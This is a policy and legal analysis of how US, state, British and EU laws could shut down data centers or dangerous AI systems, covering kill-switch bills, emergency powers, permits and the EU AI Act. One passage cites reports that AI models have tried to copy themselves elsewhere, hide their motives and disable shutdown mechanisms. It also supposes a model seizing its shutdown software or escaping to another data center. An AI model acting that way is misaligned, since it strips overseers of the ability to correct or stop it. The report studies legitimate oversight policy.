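Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a far broader bill in September 2026. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most areas, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed that threshold in 2023. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place.

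The bill would stop computers mainly by banning certain AI systems, rather than by creating an emergency order. It would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed any of six "superintelligence precursor" traits. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the ability to deceive humans or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

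The trigger is therefore what the system can do, whether or not it has done anything. Turning the system off might not be enough, because a company that kept a copy would still possess it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released before the bill was introduced, assigns the new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

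Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty," according to the summary. Until the new department existed, the Justice Department would presumably have to enforce the pause by prosecuting violators or asking for injunctions. That could take longer than an order from an agency with an officer on call. But the threat of prison might persuade executives to switch off their computers first.

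*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, which he thinks might win Republican votes. Lieu has more institutional influence. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, November 26, 2026) reports that he is about to move up from vice chair to chair of the House Democratic Caucus and wants Congress to pass shutdown powers before the current session ends.

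In September, the Senate blocked a request by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). One senator's objection defeats such a request, so this does not show how a majority would vote.

A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar companies from deploying an advanced AI system unless they gave the Energy Department the information it needed to evaluate the system. The Senate text sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. In March, Senator Sanders introduced a bill to halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards (U.S. Senate, 2026). The halt would not affect data centers already running.

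### Arguments over a direct shutdown power

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that the government should not have to improvise. Lieu says the government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", and his office calls the use of export controls against Anthropic awkward. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, wants Congress to settle the matter "before a crisis forces the question". These arguments are good because every older power that might close a data center requires officials to prove something about pollution, gas, foreign interests or reactor safety that may be unrelated to the danger.

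Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network adds an economic argument. He compares shutdown controls to the brakes that let cars go fast, and expects companies that can stop their AI agents to win more customers. This is a reason to require companies to be able to stop their systems, but not a reason to let a government official decide when to stop them. The same is true of a poll that Lieu's office cites, in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability.

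Casar argues that companies should not set their own limits. He told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". His claim is broadly true of industries whose failures can kill many people. The NRC, for example, does not let a reactor's owner decide whether it is safe to run.

One objection is that officials would close the wrong systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), by Del Schlangen, argues that the Sanders–Casar bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. The sponsors say that today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research, two of the capabilities the bill lists, so Schlangen concludes that it would outlaw the leading companies' current products. He also objects that it would punish reckless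 violations as well as intentional ones. Supporters of a pause may want to stop those products, but a bill presented as a ban on superintelligence should make that clear.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a milder version of the same problem. Its definition of losing control could cover an AI agent that misunderstood an instruction and booked the wrong flight, because the agent would be pursuing a goal that its operator did not intend. An order would have to be proportionate, so a full shutdown over a wrong booking would be unlawful. But the secretary would make the first judgment, and an innocent company could lose a week's business before a court reviewed the case.

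The broad definition could also invite abuse. The president can fire the Homeland Security Secretary, and a president might want to punish an AI company for its politics or help a competitor. The bill requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline for it. An expiration date for closure orders, like the 60-day limit Congress set on the EPA's emergency orders, would be a better safeguard because the government would have to defend a longer closure in court.

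The lack of a hearing before the order is probably constitutional. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors halt dangerous mining immediately, partly because mine operators could get a prompt response afterward. The mining law gave officials five days to respond to a request for temporary relief, the same period as in Lieu's bill. But treating silence as a refusal would let the secretary reject a company's case without giving reasons, which a court might not consider a prompt response.

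The proposed AI kill switch might not work. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that AI models have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable shutdown mechanisms. A model that had taken over its shutdown software might still be unable to keep the turbines running without fuel, so officials have a reason to keep some authority over the electricity or gas supply even if Congress passes an AI law. However, if the model had already copied itself to another company's data center, closing the first one would not stop it.

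## Powers of state governors, siting boards and local governments

State governments have a general authority to protect public health and safety, which the federal government lacks, so a state legislature can give its governor powers over private power plants that no president has. In an energy shortage, Washington's governor could order a data center to stop running its own turbines. The Texas governor's disaster powers don't require a shortage. Cities and counties rely mainly on land-use and building permits, which they can deny to block a plant before construction but which are much harder to use against one that is already running.

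### Energy-shortage laws in Washington and Ohio

Washington's governor may declare an "energy emergency" when a lack of energy "poses a clear and foreseeable danger" to public health, safety and welfare. Under the Revised Code of Washington's *Energy Supply Emergencies, Alerts*, the governor can then set controls and priorities for "the production, allocation, and consumption of energy". Energy here includes electricity, gas, petroleum and nuclear material.

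The law covers private plants. The governor can give orders to any "distributor", which includes any company that generates energy in the state, whether or not it sells any. A data center with its own turbines therefore qualifies even if it is disconnected from the grid. The governor could also restrict the burning of gas instead of issuing orders about the turbines.

Everyone affected by an order must comply immediately, whatever their contracts say. An owner can ask the governor for an exception or go straight to the state supreme court, because the law bars lower courts from hearing the case. A willful violation is a gross misdemeanor.

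The Ohio Revised Code's *Rules for energy emergencies* lets the governor restrict energy use by industrial and commercial establishments and order power producers to sell electricity. The governor must first find that an energy shortage threatens residents so "imminently and substantially" that the state has to act at once. The rules do not distinguish between energy that a business buys and energy that it generates, so a limit could apply to a data center's turbines. A first violation is a minor misdemeanor unless the company acted purposely, but a judge can order the company to comply without hearing its side first.

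Either governor could easily justify stopping an islanded plant during a gas shortage, because the gas saved could heat homes, but could not easily do so during a shortage of electricity alone. Washington's law also calls for the governor to give high priority to vital public services, which include "energy supply facilities". A data center's owner might argue that its plant qualifies, but the argument is weak if the plant serves only private computers.

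An AI system that was dangerous in some other way would not trigger either law. But if it had sabotaged power lines or pipelines, the resulting shortage might do so, and stopping the system could be a reasonable way to end the emergency.

### The Texas disaster law

The Texas Disaster Act of 1975 (the *Emergency Management* chapter of the Texas Government Code) is much broader. It defines a disaster as widespread or severe harm, or an imminent threat of it, from "any natural or man-made cause". Its examples include a "cybersecurity event" and a shortage of petroleum, natural gas or liquid fuel. An AI system's attack on hospitals' computer networks would fit this definition far better than it would fit the tests in pollution or energy law.

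After declaring a disaster, the governor "may commandeer or use any private property" if necessary to cope with it. State officers could presumably take over a data center's turbines and turn them off. The Act requires that owners be compensated, which could be very expensive in the case of a large AI campus.

The governor can also limit the sale or transportation of "combustibles", which might include the gas or diesel going to a data center. But the same sentence covers alcohol and explosives, so a court might decide that the legislature meant it for riots. Another section lets the governor control who occupies premises in a disaster area. The governor could use it to remove a data center's staff, but turbines can often run for a while under remote control.

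A company's best objection may come from a section that lets the governor disconnect a computer network from the internet when there is a serious outside threat. The section applies only to networks that belong to a state agency or to another body that gets security services from the state, so the company could argue that the legislature considered emergency control of computers and chose not to include private ones. The governor could answer that the section is about internet connections, and that the power over private property has no exception for data centers.

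Governor Greg Abbott has used the Act to close private businesses. On June 26, 2020, during the coronavirus pandemic, he ordered bars that made more than 51 percent of their revenue from alcohol to close by noon. He began allowing them to reopen in October. During the February 2021 freeze, he also used his disaster powers to direct gas producers to offer their gas to Texas power plants before sending it out of state. The directive lasted about four days. It was legally risky because the Supreme Court, in *Pennsylvania v. West Virginia* (1923), had struck down a state law that kept gas for in-state customers and reduced the supply to customers elsewhere.

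### How long the orders last

| | Washington | Ohio | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| First limit | 45 days, or 30 if the legislature is not in session and the governor does not call it | 90 days | 30 days |
| Extensions | Up to 45 days, then up to 60 at a time | Up to 60 days at a time | Up to 30 days at a time |
| Who can extend | The governor, usually with the approval of a legislative committee | The legislature | The governor alone |
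| How the legislature can end it | Concurrent resolution | Concurrent resolution, after 30 days | By passing a law |

A concurrent resolution needs a majority in both houses but not the governor's signature. In Texas, the governor could veto a law ending a state of disaster, and the legislature meets in regular session only every other year. Governor Greg Abbott renewed his coronavirus disaster declaration for more than three years.

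Ohio has the strictest limits. The Ohio Revised Code's *Governor's declaration of state of emergency; General Assembly's authority* requires a governor to wait 60 days before declaring an emergency similar to one that has expired or that the legislature has ended, unless the legislature agrees to an earlier date. Legislators can also cancel a single order without ending the emergency. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. C. R. No. 28*, for example, would cancel part of an October 2025 emergency order on intoxicating hemp.

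Washington's governor can extend an energy emergency without a legislative committee's approval if the president has declared a national emergency over energy supply. President Trump declared one in January 2025. While such a declaration is in force, legislators may have to pass a resolution to end a state emergency that they could otherwise have let expire.

### Siting certificates

A siting certificate is a state's approval to build and run a large power plant in a particular place. States differ widely on whether a self-supplied data center needs one. Ohio requires a certificate for any generating plant of at least 50 megawatts, even if it serves a single customer. California has the same threshold for thermal plants, which include gas turbines, and it counts the combined capacity of a data center's backup generators. Its Energy Commission has therefore reviewed several data centers in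 Santa Clara that planned to use grid power but had more than 50 megawatts of diesel generators. Washington's threshold for thermal plants is 350 megawatts. Texas requires no siting certificate for a power plant of any size, so Amazon's 7.65-gigawatt GW Ranch does not need one.

In 2025 the Ohio Power Siting Board approved Socrates South, a gas plant of about 200 megawatts that Williams is building in New Albany to power a Meta data center. The board's certificates typically require a company to build the facility as described in its application, obtain its other permits before starting work, limit noise, and work with the local fire department on an emergency plan.

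These conditions still apply after construction because Ohio law also forbids running a plant in violation of its certificate. The board can fine a violator after a hearing, and the state's attorney general can ask a court for an injunction.

Washington's law is more explicit about revoking a certificate. The state's siting council can suspend or revoke one if the applicant made a false statement that affected the approval, or if the owner violates its conditions, the siting law or a council order. California's grounds are similar. An owner would normally get a hearing first, so revocation would probably take months, as it does with an air permit.

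None of these grounds concerns what the computers are doing. A siting board could try to add a condition in advance, such as a duty to stop the turbines if the governor declared that the data center endangered the public. The company could object that a board created to judge power plants has no authority over computing. It might still accept the condition in exchange for faster approval, and would then find the condition harder to challenge later.

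### Zoning and use permits

Zoning ordinances divide a city or county into districts and list what owners may do in each, either automatically or with a conditional-use permit. Such a permit might cap noise or the number of generators. Local officials can generally revoke it, after notice and a hearing, if the owner breaks the conditions.

A local government's power over on-site generation depends on how carefully its ordinance defines a data center. In March 2023, Loudoun County, Virginia, approved a campus for the developer Vantage. Three months later, Vantage added eight gas turbines to its plans. The county's definition of a data center included "associated utility infrastructure", so the change needed no further review, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council's *Join Us for a Q&A on Our New Vantage Data Center*. The turbines now supply all the power for a 132-megawatt site with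 no grid connection, according to Cleanview's *Vantage VA2*.

After neighbors complained of noise, a local official backed a plan for county staff to look for ways to regulate backup generators, Northern Virginia Magazine reported. Rules limited to backup generators would not cover the turbines, because they are the site's main power supply.

Many local governments have temporarily stopped approving data centers. *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) cites a count of 80 such moratoria adopted in June 2026, compared with 59 in all of 2025. A moratorium usually affects only projects that still need approval.

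The AI Now Institute recommends an emergency clause that would let a city temporarily shut down a data center's energy supply. A conditional-use permit would be a suitable place for this clause. At an islanded site, the clause could require the owner to turn off the generators. But many rural sites are outside any city, and Texas counties generally have no zoning power.

### Stop-work orders

A building inspector can order construction to stop if the work is dangerous or lacks a permit. The order takes effect as soon as the inspector delivers or posts it, and it lasts until the owner fixes the problem. State environmental agencies can issue similar orders. In July 2026, Georgia's agency ordered a halt to construction of an off-grid power plant near Social Circle, east of Atlanta. The plant was the first of its kind to serve a data center in the state, and its developer had begun installing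 generators without the proper permits, according to Kann (2026), in *Georgia agency orders data center’s ‘pop-up’ power plant to halt construction*.

By early October both the plant and the data center had their permits. They paid a combined $41,500 in penalties, according to WSB-TV's *Data center, "pop-up" power plant fined just $41,500 after starting without permit* (2026). The order delayed the project by about three months at most.

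New Jersey was more lenient with generators that were already running. On September 22, 2026, the state fined the developer DataOne $1.07 million for 62 generators that lacked permits at its data center in Vineland, where Nebius is to provide computing for Microsoft. The state gave DataOne 45 days to get permits or shut the generators down, and let them run in the meantime (Simon, 2026, *New Jersey says DataOne’s 62 generators are illegal*). Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, had said the company should shut them down immediately.

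The fine was about 0.006 percent of Nebius's $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft. DataOne said it would apply for the permits and was moving to fuel cells, for which it already had approval. So even an order that stopped the generators might have affected the computers only temporarily.

State inspectors did not see the generators on a visit in December 2025 but found them in July. In August, journalists using an airborne thermal camera saw 45 of them running. Officials can't order the shutdown of a plant they don't know about, and trailer-mounted generators can arrive within days.

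### Building and fire codes

The owner of a finished building needs a certificate of occupancy to use it. Under the model building code that most states have adopted in some form, an official can suspend or revoke the certificate if the building violates the code or the owner supplied false information. A data center that lost its certificate could not lawfully keep operating, wherever its electricity came from.

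Fire officials can act fastest. The model fire code lets them order people out of an unsafe building at once and have utility service disconnected to remove an immediate hazard. At an islanded data center, that service could include gas, so a fire marshal might be able to have the gas company close its valve within an hour or so, without any finding about pollution or a fuel shortage.

To close a data center on safety grounds, officials would need a real hazard. Inspectors could look for one in diesel tanks, gas equipment and large batteries. In September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data center took hundreds of public services offline. A safety closure would end once the owner fixed the fault, as with a reactor safety order.

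If a site is on the grid, a local government may also try to have the electric utility shut off its power. In North Dakota, a county told an electric cooperative to cut power to part of a data center because the center's developers had not completed required work. The cooperative asked a judge to intervene and left the power on, KFGO reported.

### Public-nuisance suits

A state or city can sue to stop a public nuisance even if the owner has every permit. Private citizens can usually bring such a suit only if they suffered a harm that the general public did not. A neighbor can also sue for private nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the use of the neighbor's own land. In an urgent case, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days or even hours.

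Data-center nuisance suits so far have mostly been about noise. Residents near the Southaven turbines have sued over what Eggers (2026), in *Residents file lawsuit challenging noise pollution from Elon Musk's data center*, describes as constant noise. In Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, residents complain of a low, hard-to-measure hum from a Microsoft data center, according to Freedman (2026), in *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances*. A nuisance suit can be useful there because an ordinance's decibel limit may not capture a low-frequency sound that still keeps people awake.

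In March 2025, a bitcoin mine began operating across the street from a school in Dafter Township, Michigan. The school sued over noise from the mine's computers, and in July it won a temporary restraining order that required the mine to shut down during the lawsuit, according to Inside Climate News' *A Bitcoin mine came to Michigan’s Upper Peninsula* (2025). By October the two sides were in mediation. Because the order applied to the mine itself, the mine could not have avoided it by switching to another source of power.

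A state attorney general might try to bring a public-nuisance suit over a dangerous AI system. Nuisance law protects public safety, and a nuisance need not involve pollution or noise. The state would have a strong case if the system were disabling emergency phone lines, but a weaker one if it had not yet harmed anyone. Some courts also resist new uses of nuisance law. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of opioid painkillers.

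### The diesel generators in Lowell

A Massachusetts court limited a data center's generators in August 2026, but only those the owner had not yet installed. The Markley Group runs the 352,000-square-foot data center in a dense residential part of Lowell, GBH (2026) reported. The company had air permits for 19 backup generators and applied for eight more, according to InsideLowell. Residents challenged the new permit within the state's environmental agency, whose commissioner rejected their appeal on July 10. They then asked a court to intervene.

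On August 10, Judge C. William Barrett paused the part of the permit that covered four diesel generators not yet installed. The pause was to last while the lawsuit continued, according to *Court Orders Markley to Pause Lowell Data Center Expansion* (2026), a press release from the Conservation Law Foundation, which represents the residents. The residents argue that the agency did not properly consider how much pollution the neighborhood already had.

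The judge acted a month after the agency's decision, which is fast for a permit dispute. But he did not restrict the installed generators, and Markley's computers do not normally depend on them. An order against generators that were already powering computers would have been harder to win.

### When state law overrides local rules

Cities and counties get their powers from the state, which can take them back through preemption. Arkansas's Act 851 of 2023 prohibited local governments from discriminating against crypto mines and data centers. When one county introduced new noise limits that October, the company Jones Digital sued. Federal judge Lee Rudofsky concluded that the limits violated the state law and barred officials from enforcing them, according to Protos' *Loud Arkansas crypto mine wins legal battle to stay loud*.

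The county then settled. It agreed to pay Jones Digital $90,000 and not to adopt "discriminatory rules" or special taxes for the mines, Little Rock Public Radio (2024) reported. A county under such a law could still enforce a fire code that applied to every business.

West Virginia's House Bill 2014, passed in 2025, prevents cities and counties from using zoning, noise or similar ordinances to limit data centers and on-site power systems that the state has certified. Ohio's siting law also bars local governments from requiring their own permits for a plant that has a state certificate. Opponents in these states have to persuade state officials instead.

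### Vested rights

A developer with a valid permit who has spent a lot of money relying on it usually gains a "vested right" to finish the project under the old rules. Many states require substantial construction first, but Texas generally applies the rules in effect on the date of the first permit application. A city that changed its zoning after approving a data center's turbines might therefore be unable to apply the change to them.

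Developers also argue against moratoria on constitutional grounds, claiming that their existing permits are property and that a moratorium takes that property without compensation or a fair procedure. Arnold & Porter found that no court had ruled on the merits of these claims by August 2026, but that some local governments had withdrawn their moratoria or settled.

Vested rights protect lawful projects against new rules, but they do not excuse violations of the earlier rules and give little protection if the approval itself was unlawful. In 2026 a Virginia court invalidated three data-center rezonings because the county had advertised the proposed ordinances before the public could inspect them.

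A harmful business has no guaranteed right to operate forever. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking in a neighborhood where a brickyard had operated before the houses were built. The owner said the ban had reduced the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000, but the Court did not require compensation. A state with good evidence that a data center was endangering people could rely on that case.

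### Federal objections to a state shutdown

Valid federal law overrides a conflicting state order, so a lawful section 202(c) order to run a grid-connected plant would prevail over a state order to close it.

States have the least freedom with nuclear reactors. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a state may refuse new reactors for economic reasons but may not regulate radiation safety. Courts may look past the reason a state gives. In 2013, a federal appeals court struck down Vermont laws that could have closed the Vermont Yankee reactor because it found that legislators had acted out of concern about radiation. A state might have a better chance in court if its governor closed a reactor because of the computers it powered, since that motive would not be about radiation.

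The federal government might also invoke national defense, as it has in the Southaven case. But a private company is not exempt from state safety laws just because the Pentagon is a customer. *United States v. Washington* (2022) bars states from singling out the federal government or its contractors for worse treatment. A shutdown order would therefore be easier to defend if it was based on a law that applied to every data center, and harder to defend if state officials had criticized the company's military work.

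The federal government could also challenge a shutdown order that openly relied on the danger of AI. In December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to fight state AI laws in court. Trump's order does not cancel any state law, so the task force would have to show a judge that the state had violated the Constitution or a federal statute. The judge could suspend the shutdown within days if that argument looked strong, but the owner would have to keep the turbines off until then.

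## British, Irish and European Union powers

British ministers can stop a data center's private turbines during a fuel or electricity emergency, whether or not the site has a grid connection. In a more serious emergency, they can also make temporary regulations, which could cover a dangerous AI system that had not affected energy supplies. The American president has no equivalent power.

European Union law works mainly through national authorities. It specifies when they must suspend a polluting plant and which gas customers they must protect in a shortage. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can have an AI model taken off the market but cannot turn off a generator.

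### The Energy Act 1976

In December 1973, when oil was short and coal miners were refusing overtime, Parliament passed the *Fuel and Electricity (Control) Act 1973*, which gave ministers temporary control over energy. A few weeks later the government limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week. The *Energy Act 1976* replaced the temporary powers with lasting ones.

Section 1 lets the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, regulate or prohibit the production, supply, acquisition or use of electricity, gas, petroleum or any other fuel. Section 2 lets the minister give directions to individual companies. The minister could direct a company with its own turbines to stop producing electricity, or forbid it to burn gas for that purpose. The minister could also direct a gas supplier not to supply the company's site, and authorize the supplier to disregard its contract. These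 powers do not depend on a grid connection or a sale of electricity.

Most of these powers cannot be used until the monarch, on ministers' advice, makes an Order in Council under section 3. An Order requires either an international obligation to take emergency measures when fuel supplies fall or may fall, or an "actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies" that makes exceptional powers necessary. The second test is looser than the one for the US president's emergency ban on burning gas or oil, which requires a lasting national shortage.

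An Order based on a domestic emergency lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. Long parliamentary breaks don't count toward the 28 days, so an Order made at the start of the summer recess could last about ten weeks without a vote. With approval it lasts up to 12 months, and Parliament can renew it for a year at a time.

Under one part of section 1, the minister may regulate or prohibit the use of a fuel or electricity without an emergency if that seems desirable to conserve energy. The minister must first consult organizations that represent the people affected. Ministers have used this kind of power to limit the heating of offices and shops. An order forbidding data centers to generate their own power from gas would fit the wording of the section, but ministers would have to explain how it saved energy if the data centers then drew the same power from the grid.

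A minister who feared an AI system would risk acting unlawfully by using energy conservation as a pretext for shutting it down. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that ministers must use a statutory power to promote the purposes of the statute. The same principle would apply to a direction against a dangerous data center during an unrelated oil crisis. If the AI system were attacking the electricity network, the direction would serve the Act's purpose.

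Section 96 of the Electricity Act 1989 gives the minister a narrower power over generators. The minister can direct a licensed or exempt generator to do, or not to do, a particular thing to protect electrical installations or to mitigate a civil emergency that may disrupt electricity supplies.

### Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the broadest British power that could close a data center. It defines an emergency by the harm threatened, whatever its cause. The harm can be serious damage to human welfare, to the environment, or to national security through war or terrorism. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption of health services, communications, or supplies of energy, food or money. An AI system that was disabling hospitals or helping someone release a pathogen would meet this definition.

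The emergency must have begun or be about to begin, and the need for regulations must be urgent. Ministers must also be satisfied that existing law might be too slow or not effective enough. If a direction under the Energy Act would solve the problem quickly, they should use that instead. The monarch normally makes the regulations by Order in Council, but a senior minister can make them alone if arranging an Order would cause serious delay.

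Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including confiscating property with or without compensation. They could order a company to stop its computers and turbines and let officials enter the site to check. The regulations must be proportionate to the emergency and compatible with human rights law, and a court can strike them down if they are not.

The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The maximum prison sentence they can set for disobedience is three months. That is a weak deterrent for executives with billions of pounds at stake, so ministers might rely more on the power to enter the site and switch off equipment.

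No government has yet used Part 2. During the coronavirus pandemic, ministers relied on public health law and a new Act instead. A model that was merely capable of causing a disaster would be a difficult first case, because ministers would need evidence that the disaster was about to happen.

### Suspending or revoking a British environmental permit

In England, a plant needs an environmental permit from the Environment Agency if its combustion units have a combined capacity of 50 megawatts or more, measured by the energy in the fuel they can burn. A fairly efficient gas plant of that size produces about 19 megawatts of electricity, so nearly any plant that powers a large AI data center needs a permit. Many conventional data centers need one too, because the agency adds up the capacity of their backup diesel generators. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own regulators and similar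 rules.

If the agency considers that a plant creates a risk of serious pollution, it can serve a suspension notice without first holding a hearing, even if the owner is complying with the permit. The plant must then stay shut, to the extent the notice specifies, until the agency withdraws the notice or the owner wins an appeal.

Revoking a permit takes longer than suspending it, because the agency must give at least 20 working days' notice and the permit normally stays in force until any appeal is decided. A regulator that needed to act quickly would therefore suspend the permit first. In the United States, by contrast, the EPA's emergency order lasts only 60 days unless the EPA sues.

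The Environment Agency could not treat dangerous computing as pollution, because English permit law defines pollution as a harmful emission and an emission as a release of substances, vibrations, heat or noise. Noise from the cooling fans could count as pollution.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

In Britain, proposals to let ministers close data centers have mainly been made through a bill that began as an update to cybersecurity rules. The government introduced it in November 2025, and the Commons passed it on June 16, 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). It would regulate larger data centers as essential services. Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* explains that the definition of a data center service covers supporting infrastructure such as the power supply, which would presumably include on-site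 turbines.

Clause 43 would let ministers give directions to regulated companies to protect national security. In February, the Liberal Democrat MP David Chadwick proposed adding an explicit power to require companies to "remove, disable or modify hardware", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026). In August, the government proposed a similar power that would let a senior minister order a data center to disable or remove a particular vendor's equipment and keep the vendor's identity secret, according to Martin's *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (2026). If one vendor had made all of a site's processors, or all of its turbines, such an order could stop the computers. But the order would have to be based on a national security risk connected with the vendor, so the power fits a compromised foreign component much better than a dangerous model.

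Backbench MPs proposed an amendment that would give the government a direct power to close data centers if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk", according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Labour MP Alex Sobel led the amendment, and the campaign group ControlAI published the text as *Alex Sobel's amendment*. The bill went to the House of Lords without it, and three peers, Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding, then proposed a close variant.

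The peers' clause, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would allow regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers or widely deployed AI systems. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- an important computer network or system had suffered a security or operational compromise;
- the use or operation of an AI system had caused or contributed to it;
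- the compromise was reasonably likely to help cause large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The first condition could exclude some of the worst cases. If a model was helping its operators design a biological weapon but had not interfered with any computer network, the minister could not use the legal power. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill before the US Congress, does not require a compromised network.

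In other ways, the peers' clause is more practical than the American bill. It would require data center operators to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before resuming. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. The owner could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation.

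The clause also makes neglecting those preparations a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, but does not expressly make it a crime to disobey the shutdown order itself. The powers to close premises and turn off systems likewise depend on a suspected offense. The regulations could probably fill this gap by making obedience one of the operator's duties, but they would take time to write, so the power would not exist on the day the bill became law.

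Clement-Jones also proposed that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, should be able to suspend a frontier system that failed its safety standards. In October the government offered its own clause on AI companies. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article (Smith, 2026), says ministers could inspect the companies, test their models and impose sanctions on those that did not comply. The bill could cover a developer anywhere in the world if a British energy company or data center used its model. Powers to inspect and test would help ministers discover a danger, but would not let them order a data center to shut down.

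British powers would have little effect on a model running in Texas. Smith points out that Britain has no general-purpose model developers of its own and depends on American and Chinese ones. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) covers the related argument that British firms must reduce their reliance on foreign technology.

The bill was still not law in early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords were due to take up the Commons' response on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Until it passes, ministers who wanted to close a data center because of its AI system would have to rely on the Civil Contingencies Act.

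### The EU's rule on dangerous plants

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive requires each member state to suspend operation of a plant, or the relevant part of it, if a breach of its permit poses an immediate danger to human health or threatens immediate and significant harm to the environment. The suspension lasts until the plant complies again. An American agency in the same position may choose to impose a fine and a deadline instead.

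The directive covers combustion plants with a total fuel input of at least 50 megawatts. Britain, which wrote its rules while it was an EU member, uses the same threshold. A developer cannot avoid the directive by using many small engines, because their combined capacity counts toward the threshold. Smaller plants fall under a separate directive with lighter rules.

A 2024 revision, which member states had to adopt by July 1, 2026, lets authorities suspend some plants when the danger is less immediate. They may do so if a breach continues to endanger health or significantly harm the environment and the owner has not made the repairs that inspectors called for.

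The European Court of Justice interpreted the directive strictly in a case about the Ilva steelworks in Taranto, Italy. Italy had passed special laws that repeatedly gave the plant more time to reduce its pollution. Residents sued in Milan, and the court there asked the European court how to interpret the directive. On June 25, 2024, the European court ruled that a government may not keep extending the deadline when a plant poses serious and significant risks to health and the environment, and that the plant's operation must then be suspended. Residents near a data center could cite the ruling if a government kept giving dangerous turbines more time to comply in order to help its AI industry.

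However, a modern gas plant will seldom be that dangerous. Exceeding an annual limit on nitrogen oxides, for example, would breach the permit but might not put anyone in immediate danger.

### Who loses gas first in the EU

A 2017 EU regulation requires member states to protect household gas customers in a shortage. States can extend this protection to small businesses, essential social services such as hospitals, and some district heating, which pipes heat from a central plant to many buildings. Large data centers do not qualify under any of these categories.

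Each country has a plan with three crisis levels: early warning, alert and emergency. In the first two, gas companies are expected to deal with the problem through the market, for example by paying large customers to use less. At the emergency level, when market measures are not enough, the authorities can order customers to stop using gas. The plan determines which industrial customers lose supply first.

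The regulation lets a country put a critical gas-fired plant ahead of certain protected customers if losing the plant could severely damage the electricity system. An islanded plant supplies nothing to that system, so it could not qualify, which makes a data center that leaves the grid easier to cut off in a gas shortage.

### Article 93 of the AI Act

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 93, it can request that a model's provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. A provider that refuses a request faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual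 revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These measures concern the supply of a model to other people. If an American company sold access to a model running in Texas and the Commission had it withdrawn, the company could comply by blocking its European customers while the computers kept serving everyone else. The American export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 had a similar effect.

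The Act is weaker still against unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act's introductory recitals add that the duties should not apply to a company's own model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company using an unreleased model to speed up its own research could probably keep it running.

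The Act defines "recall" to include "disabling the use" of an AI system, but only one "made available to deployers", meaning the people or organizations that use it. The Commission could argue that a company using its own system is also a deployer. That reading is strained, because a company does not normally make a system available to itself.

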